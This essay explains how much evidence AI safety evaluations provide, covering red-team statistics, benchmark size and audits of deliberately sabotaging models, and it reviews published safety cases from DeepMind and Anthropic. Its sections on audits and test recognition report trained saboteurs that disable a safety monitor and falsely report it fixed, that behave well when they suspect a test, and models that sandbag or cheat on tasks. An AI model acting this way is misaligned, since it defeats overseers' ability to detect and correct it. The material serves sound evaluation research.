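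How much a result supports a claim also depends on the rival claim. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, give the example of "90 percent of swans are white". If the rival is "all swans are black", a single white swan is enough to refute it. If the rival is "fewer than 80 percent of swans are white", one white swan provides almost no support for the original claim, and a large sample is needed. They object that Mayo's definition of severity leaves out the rival claim.

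Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states both rivals and works out the evidence exactly. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it elicits harm from an acceptable one.
2. One trial then comes out clean with probability 1 − *q*₁ for the unsafe model and 1 − *q*₀ for the acceptable one.
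3. If the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply, so *n* trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ or (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ.
4. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, ((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

The unsafe model is in the numerator, so a ratio below 1 favours safety, and a smaller ratio is stronger evidence. Taking log₂ and dropping the minus sign converts the ratio to bits. The table applies the formula to four evaluations, using rates Kaur chose for illustration. The last column shows how a clean result changes the opinion of someone who initially thought the model had a 50 percent chance of being safe.

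| Evaluation | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Ratio | Bits | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.375 | 44% |
| One expert campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| One campaign that breaks almost any model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Five campaigns that break most models | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 | 12% |

Passing the 520 prompts barely changes the estimate, because even the unsafe model would produce harm on only one prompt in a thousand and so would pass the whole set 59 percent of the time. A single campaign by a skilled attacker provides about eight times as much evidence, equivalent to roughly 4,400 of the fixed prompts.

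The campaign in the third row succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, so surviving it is no evidence of safety. Many developers publish only an attack success rate, without the rate against acceptable models that readers need to tell this campaign from the useful one.

This case is also a problem for severity. An unsafe model would have failed with a probability of 90 percent, so the claim of safety seems to have passed a fairly severe test, yet the result is no evidence for it. Mayo has a possible answer, because her full definition also requires the result to agree with the claim, and a clean result agrees poorly with the claim if a safe model would produce one only 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio handles the case without a separate judgement about agreement.

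Trials are easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial, because the messages are not independent. A second trial has to start over, with no information carried over from the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in their own favour.

### An upper bound on the rate of harm

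The likelihood ratio requires two rates that an evaluator may not know. A clean result also supports a weaker statement that requires neither. If the true rate of harm is *p*, then *n* independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful output more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in an article about trials in which nothing had gone wrong.

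If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful outputs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 percent, or about one in 701. A developer can always report this number, and it is more useful than "we observed no harmful outputs" because it shows how high a rate the test failed to rule out. If users sent a model a million prompts like those in the 520-prompt test every day, a rate just under 0.57 percent would mean more than 5,000 harmful outputs a day.

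### Eight benchmarks and the harms they could detect

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used sets of safety prompts. The largest contains 2,100 questions, and the two most cited collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400. The table shows how often a model with a given true rate of harm would get a clean result anyway.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
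|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight sets are large enough to catch a model that causes harm once in 100 prompts, but none is large enough to catch one that does so once in 1,000. For very rare harms, adding enough prompts is impractical. If an evaluation can use at most 100,000 prompts, and the question is whether a model has a certain rate of harm or half that rate, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than half when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured it well. If it is, developers will need another kind of evidence.

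Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Kaur simulated a comparison between a model that causes harm on 1 percent of prompts and an improved version that does so on 0.5 percent. Power ranged from 15 percent for the smallest set to 59 percent for the largest, with AdvBench at 23 percent. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer who halved the rate of harm would therefore usually get much the same inconclusive result on AdvBench as one who made no improvement.

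All of these figures depend on assumed rates of harm. Kaur took the rates from the few published estimates and applied the same ones to every benchmark, so the figures differ only because the benchmarks differ in size. The audit does not rank the benchmarks by quality, partly because they measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm that could benefit if customers concluded that standard benchmarks were not enough. But the formulas are simple enough that anyone can check the table with a calculator.

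### Prompts that resemble each other too much, or users too little

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write a few templates and generate many variations of each. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less than a full trial. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

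where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, this raises the upper bound from 0.57 to about 2 percent. In the extreme case, where every prompt in a family gets the same result, 520 prompts built from 26 templates amount to 26 trials, and the bound is about 11 percent.

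Published reports rarely contain enough detail for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that are risky (95 percent interval: 0.33 to 3.09 percent), but not how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

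Running more trials does not show how a model behaves on kinds of prompts the test leaves out. A clean result puts an upper bound on the rate of harm only for prompts like those tested, because a model could be harmless on every kind of request in the benchmark and harmful on every other kind. Anyone who applies the result to real use has to assume that real prompts are like the test prompts.

Kaur checked that assumption by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real questions on a scale of textual similarity. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, which was never their purpose. It does not show whether they represent real attacks. Testing that would require a large collection of genuine attacks, and Kaur knows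 of no public one. Other researchers have shown that models which refuse a harmful request may comply when somebody puts it in the past tense, translates it, encodes it or presents it as role-play. A model can therefore pass a fixed list of prompts by learning to refuse their particular wording.

### Trying the test on a model with a planted fault

To use the likelihood ratio, an evaluator needs *q*₁, the probability that the procedure would expose an unsafe model. The evaluator can't estimate it from the model under test, because nobody knows whether that model is unsafe. Estimating it requires a *positive control*, which here is a model deliberately made unsafe. If the procedure misses the planted fault, a clean result on another model is weak evidence that the other model is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests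 catch them. Some researchers have begun to report this.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a second experiment from 2025, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs did not have enough information to identify them.

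In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company and added two benign versions for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor who did not know which models were which then had two hours to read the results.

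The auditor classified all five models correctly, but the automated agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged scores over thousands of them, because even the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones.

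Three out of three is encouraging, but the formula for the upper bound works for successes too. An audit that catches only 37 percent of such saboteurs would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three. An audit that wrongly accuses three quarters of benign models would have about a 6 percent chance of clearing both benign models. The experiment shows that the audit can catch a saboteur, but not how reliably. These saboteurs also had no training in concealment, and the study's title limits its claim to overt saboteurs.

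*AuditBench* has a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

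| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. It worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse.

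Suppose an audit detects 22.2 percent of hidden faults and never raises a false alarm. The likelihood ratio for a clean audit is 0.778, almost the same as for the 520 prompts in the first example. With a detection rate of 58 percent, the ratio would be 0.42, which cuts the odds of a hidden fault by more than half. Assuming no false alarms favours the audit, and *AuditBench* can't test that assumption because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to guess. A complete calibration would also need models without a planted fault, such as the two in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment.

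An average can also hide large differences between faults. Using only conversation, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. An evaluator therefore needs the detection rate for the particular fault they are concerned about. Even that rate may overstate how often the agent would find a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small and recognisable part of a model, so problems that arise more diffusely in ordinary training could be harder to find.

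### When the model recognises the test

A detection rate measured on a positive control applies to another model only if both models respond to the test in the same way. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well during it and differently afterwards. In that case *q*₁ is lower than the control's rate, and the clean result is weaker evidence.

If an unsafe model has an 80 percent chance of recognising a whole evaluation and behaving perfectly throughout, it will pass at least 80 percent of the time. An acceptable model can't pass more than 100 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass, unsafe to acceptable, can't fall below 0.8. A clean result therefore provides at most 0.32 bits of evidence, however many trials the evaluator runs. Kaur makes the more general point that if a single choice by the model governs all of its answers, extra trials can't reveal more than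 that choice does.

In a simulated conversation, an employee ordered one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to deploy another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur stated that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, asked whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that refusing in a test might earn it more trust and autonomy for later sabotage. It then refused, so anyone who saw only its actions would have recorded a pass. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that future positive controls should include saboteurs that notice evaluations and hide what they are doing.

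Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. The independent evaluator METR reviewed it in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR expected that models could recognise artificial scenarios, and it objected that Anthropic had relied on such scenarios without thoroughly studying how recognition affected behaviour. It also listed some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

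Some evaluators now measure whether models recognise a test as well as how they behave in it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to test whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, says it has since used the study's methods on unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) discusses sabotage tests that included Mythos Preview, in which the software environment was indistinguishable from real use. It concludes that sabotage rates of zero are still not a clean safety claim, because the tasks themselves hinted at a test.

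### When a small benchmark is enough

Small benchmarks can still be informative. Kaur wrote partly to oppose the view that they are worthless, and the same formula supports Kaur's position. If an unsafe model would cause harm on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, a clean result on 520 independent prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, or 3.8 bits, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of almost 14. A clean result on 138 prompts would halve the odds, and one on 458 would cut them tenfold.

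The number of prompts an evaluation needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should approve the release only if the evidence lowers the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100. If unsafe models cause harm on 1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on half as many, the model must get through 915 prompts without causing harm. If the unsafe rate is 0.01 percent and the acceptable rate is still half that, it must get through about 92,000. A benchmark large enough to test for a common harm can therefore be nearly useless for a rare one, and a developer can calculate this before running it.

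Kaur also argues that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In the example with rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and one harmful output in 520 provides 2.8. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread because both results favour the safer hypothesis. The unsafe model would have produced about five harmful outputs and the acceptable one between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either. When the rates are ten times lower, a single failure counts against the model by 0.63 bits, while a clean result favours it by only 0.38. A harmful output that others can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of producing it, which no number of clean trials can disprove. For a catastrophic harm, whether the model is capable of it at all may be the more important question.

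### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The task is usually a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. A study with few participants will probably find no significant difference between the groups even if the model helps a great deal. The developer may then report "no significant difference", and readers may take this to mean that the model gives no dangerous help.

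*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. Before the study, researchers decide on the smallest effect that would worry them. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, of the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. If they can reject the hypothesis in both directions, they may claim that any effect is smaller than the limit they set. With the usual 5 percent threshold, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the limits.

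Suppose the limit is 15 percentage points. In a study with 50 people in each group, 20 percent succeed without the model and 28 percent succeed with it. The difference of 8 points is not statistically significant, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the 90 percent interval runs from about −6 to 22 points, which includes effects well above the limit, so the study fails the equivalence test. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. The study now passes the equivalence test because the whole interval is below the limit. It provides better evidence that the model is safe by this standard, even though the developer would have to report a significant difference, which sounds worse.

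An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety, because a study that is too small can't pass. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, since in this field missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance so that no one can choose the limit after seeing the data.

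Choosing the limit still requires judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement in performance as an example of the smallest effect that would be worrying. A developer who adopted that limit could pass the test with a model that made people four times as capable of causing harm. "Uplift is below our limit" would then be true and well supported, but it would rule out much less than most readers would suppose.

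## Safety cases with weak or undefined claims

An uplift study or a clean result supports a statement about one experiment. To decide whether to deploy a model, a company needs to combine many such results into an argument that the model is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models.

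Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its billing software. The *top claim* of its safety case might be "over the next six months, the agent will not cause a loss of more than $1 million." Two *sub-claims* could support this. The first is that the agent cannot change live systems without a person's approval, and the second is that the approvers would notice any change that could cause such a loss. The evidence might be a list of the agent's permissions and a trial in which engineers secretly added harmful changes to the approvers' queue. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, approvers in the trial checked ten changes a day, but they will soon have to check five hundred. The company has to answer the defeater, weaken the claim, or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

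The company could also make the case easier to support without making the agent safer. It could replace "$1 million" with the undefined term "serious loss". It could cover only losses the agent causes on purpose, which leaves out mistakes. It could add the condition "provided that staff follow the approval procedure" in an appendix, although busy staff are likely to skip the procedure. Or it could test the agent on fifty sample tasks and publish the results under the heading "The agent does not make costly errors". Most managers would read that heading as a claim about the next six months, although the tests support only a claim about the fifty tasks.

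### The Nimrod and Leveson's objection

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and left about 40 percent of the hazards it did identify "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

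Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe.

One reply is that a safety case can include a search for objections. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to work this way. Its users look for objections, called defeaters, at every step, and may write *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion. They should accept the conclusion only when no credible doubt remains that could change it.

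*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a published AI safety case and also follows Leveson's advice. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

### DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Because it is hard to prove that a model has no such aims, Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them. As Barrett and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument has two branches:

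1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the first branch, DeepMind compared the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

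The second branch relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to do something subversive and hide it, and another required it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. In nine of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only by noticing that it had to change a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

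This design is sensible because, if severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind needs to show only that one is missing. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for releasing the tests and for being "unusually explicit" about the argument's structure and some of its weak points. Phuong and colleagues noted that AI agents work faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm, that a company might oversee them less closely to save money, and that a model might underperform on purpose. They called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers not to rely much on the human scores.

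Many of the reviewers' objections were therefore defeaters that DeepMind itself had listed. Listing them was honest but did not answer them. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, and it neither estimated the risk that these defeaters left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

### What "severe harm" and "deployment Y" mean

The top claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", whatever the model's aims. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They excluded a self-driving car crash, included human extinction, and left society to draw the line somewhere in between.

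Barrett and colleagues reply that society has not drawn a line, so the developer must draw it. They point out that New York's RAISE Act puts catastrophic harm at death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For their own review, they set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

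The definition affects whether the argument works, because DeepMind's comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

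But only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' own definition, since Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. Perhaps neither was severe by DeepMind's description. Nobody can refute the assumption about employees until somebody sets a threshold, so it looks stronger than it is. Both incidents were accidents, and a defender could add that DeepMind was concerned with sabotage, but the top claim isn't limited to sabotage.

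"Model X" and "deployment Y" are placeholders that DeepMind never filled in. The evidence concerns particular versions of Gemini, and Phuong and colleagues described the deployment only as "internal", which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees also maintain Android, Chrome and Search. They did not specify which teams would use the model, what it could access or who would check its work. They also did not say whether "model" includes the tools, memory and software that turn a language model into an agent.

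The claim also varies in strength. In the abstract, Phuong and colleagues call the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. The top claim omits both "almost certainly" and the mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood the wider wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. On that reading, the top claim is substantive, but the tests support only a much narrower one.

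### From poor test scores to "could not cause severe harm"

The reviewers weighed the tests using *confirmation theory*, judging whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

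A model that reliably noticed when it had to change a configuration file would have passed most of the awareness tests, so Gemini's failures are good evidence that it does not reliably notice this. They are weaker evidence about how much it would know about its situation in deployment, because a model could fail the tests and still learn a great deal from its instructions, stored notes or earlier sessions. A model could also fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly.

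The stealth results were also mixed. Barrett and colleagues drew most of their support from tests of whether models could cover their tracks and evade a monitor. Failure at a longer strategic task might only have shown poor planning. In another test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion.

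Getting from the scores to the top claim takes at least six further premises. The table adds them one at a time.

| Claim | Premise it adds | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini could not do the test tasks | It was trying, and the testers got the best out of it | DeepMind acknowledged that it might underperform on purpose, but did not rule this out |
| Gemini lacks stealth or awareness in general | The tasks are a fair sample of these abilities | Partly shown for stealth; the awareness tests amount to about three distinct tests |
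| The deployed system lacks them too | Tools, memory and other software do not supply them | DeepMind mainly tested the model alone and did not describe the deployed system |
| The system could not cause severe harm by scheming | Oversight works at least as well on AI as on people, and is enough to stop all but the most skilled | An analogy, without the threat modelling or examples that DeepMind's diagram cites |
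| The system could not cause severe harm at all | Scheming is the only route to severe harm | DeepMind did not argue for this |
| This will stay true until the next assessment | Updates and new models will not change the answer | DeepMind limited the case to immediate successors within four months, without measurable conditions |

One of the reviewers' scenarios shows why the fifth premise matters. An engineer gives a coding agent broad access to systems close to live ones. The agent changes some settings, a reviewer misses the danger, and under ordinary load the new settings bring down cloud services that hospitals and airlines rely on. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this harm, so it could happen even if DeepMind's test results for Gemini are entirely correct.

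The last premise is awkward because developers are working to make it false. An agent is more useful if it understands its situation. It is also more useful if it can plan and can model what people believe, and both abilities help with stealth.

If a reader thinks each premise is 90 percent likely, given those above it, the chance that all six hold is about 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 26 percent. These figures show how much confidence this argument can provide by itself. The probability that the top claim is true could be higher, because other safeguards might prevent severe harm even if a premise fails.

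Barrett and colleagues recommend either narrowing the top claim or adding arguments for the missing premises. Narrowing is easier, but it would leave DeepMind with a well-supported claim about some tests and an open question about deployment.

The reviewers may have applied too strict a standard. They judged the case as a basis for deployment but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. DeepMind cites it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. Placeholders and a missing system description are much easier to excuse in a research paper. Barrett and colleagues themselves say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

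### Why the reviewers published no likelihood ratios

The reviewers gave their judgements in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Using numbers instead might have caused problems, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness fails a test 90 percent of the time. If a model that has the narrow skill being tested would fail only 10 percent of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the narrow claim. For the broad claim, the reviewer has to guess how often a model with awareness that matters in deployment would fail the test, because no experiment has measured that rate. A guess of 60 percent gives a ratio of 1.5, and a guess of 30 percent gives a ratio of 3.

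Combining tests magnifies the problem. Eleven independent failures with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 86, which seems like strong evidence. But if the eleven tests provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the combined ratio is about 3.4.

Barrett and colleagues say they left the numbers out because the likelihoods would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. They add that the main disagreements are about whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment. A precise calculation would not settle either question. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

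The word "weak" also has a drawback, because readers can't check whether it means a ratio of 1.5 or 3 and can't combine it with evidence from elsewhere. A range of ratios, along with the guesses behind it, would have shown readers which assumptions mattered most.

More tests of the same kind would not be enough for the most dangerous systems. Safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could do severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use. So the reviewers also want other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how the company manages changes.

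### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are similar to safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material. METR has generally agreed that the risk was low, but it has often found that the reports' arguments did not fully support that conclusion.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. One of its three main claims was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning when "taking on complex tasks".

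Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide what it was doing on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex the tasks had to be. Anthropic also used the claim to argue that Opus 4 had not distorted the results of its alignment tests by recognising them. But a model might learn to recognise a test without elaborate reasoning, so a claim about complex tasks would not rule this out. METR suggested stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer hide what it was doing.

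Anthropic also cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex work. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because a very capable model might be just as easy to trick.

Anthropic revised its report in response. An earlier draft of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones. In one case, Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

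In its later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in the model. METR agreed, as almost anyone would, because the claim only describes what Anthropic found. It is reassuring only to the extent that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

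METR also objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion. On one set of long programming tasks, METR had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10 percent of runs. Such cheating is much less serious than planning a catastrophe, but because Anthropic stated no limit, a reader cannot tell what rate would have counted against the model.

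In a related request, METR asked for falsifiable claims about the abilities a model would need for sabotage. After Anthropic revised the report in March 2026, METR withdrew that objection and seven others, but not the one about misbehaviour.

### A survey whose lowest answer was "<50%"

In another report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

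The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that an employee who chose it might have put the chance anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. Sixteen such answers would therefore not have shown that anyone thought the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting employees enter any percentage.

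Three employees first said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer.

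METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was still one-sided, because only employees whose answers implied more risk had to explain themselves. The survey's wording also favored answers that implied less risk. For example, one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

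Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. If Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher, it cannot fully automate AI research. But METR noted that AI could speed up progress dangerously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

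METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and dropped that objection from an updated version of its review, but its main criticisms of the survey remained. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. The conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic's safety case didn't justify it, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

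### Different claims about the same threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes more graded claims. It describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The second claim alone leaves a considerable chance that the safeguards fail, but modest claims can combine into a stronger one. If "very unlikely" meant 2 percent and "somewhat likely" meant 60 percent, the chance of undetected misalignment that the safeguards failed to contain would be 0.8 percent.

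The report also covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted parts of a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

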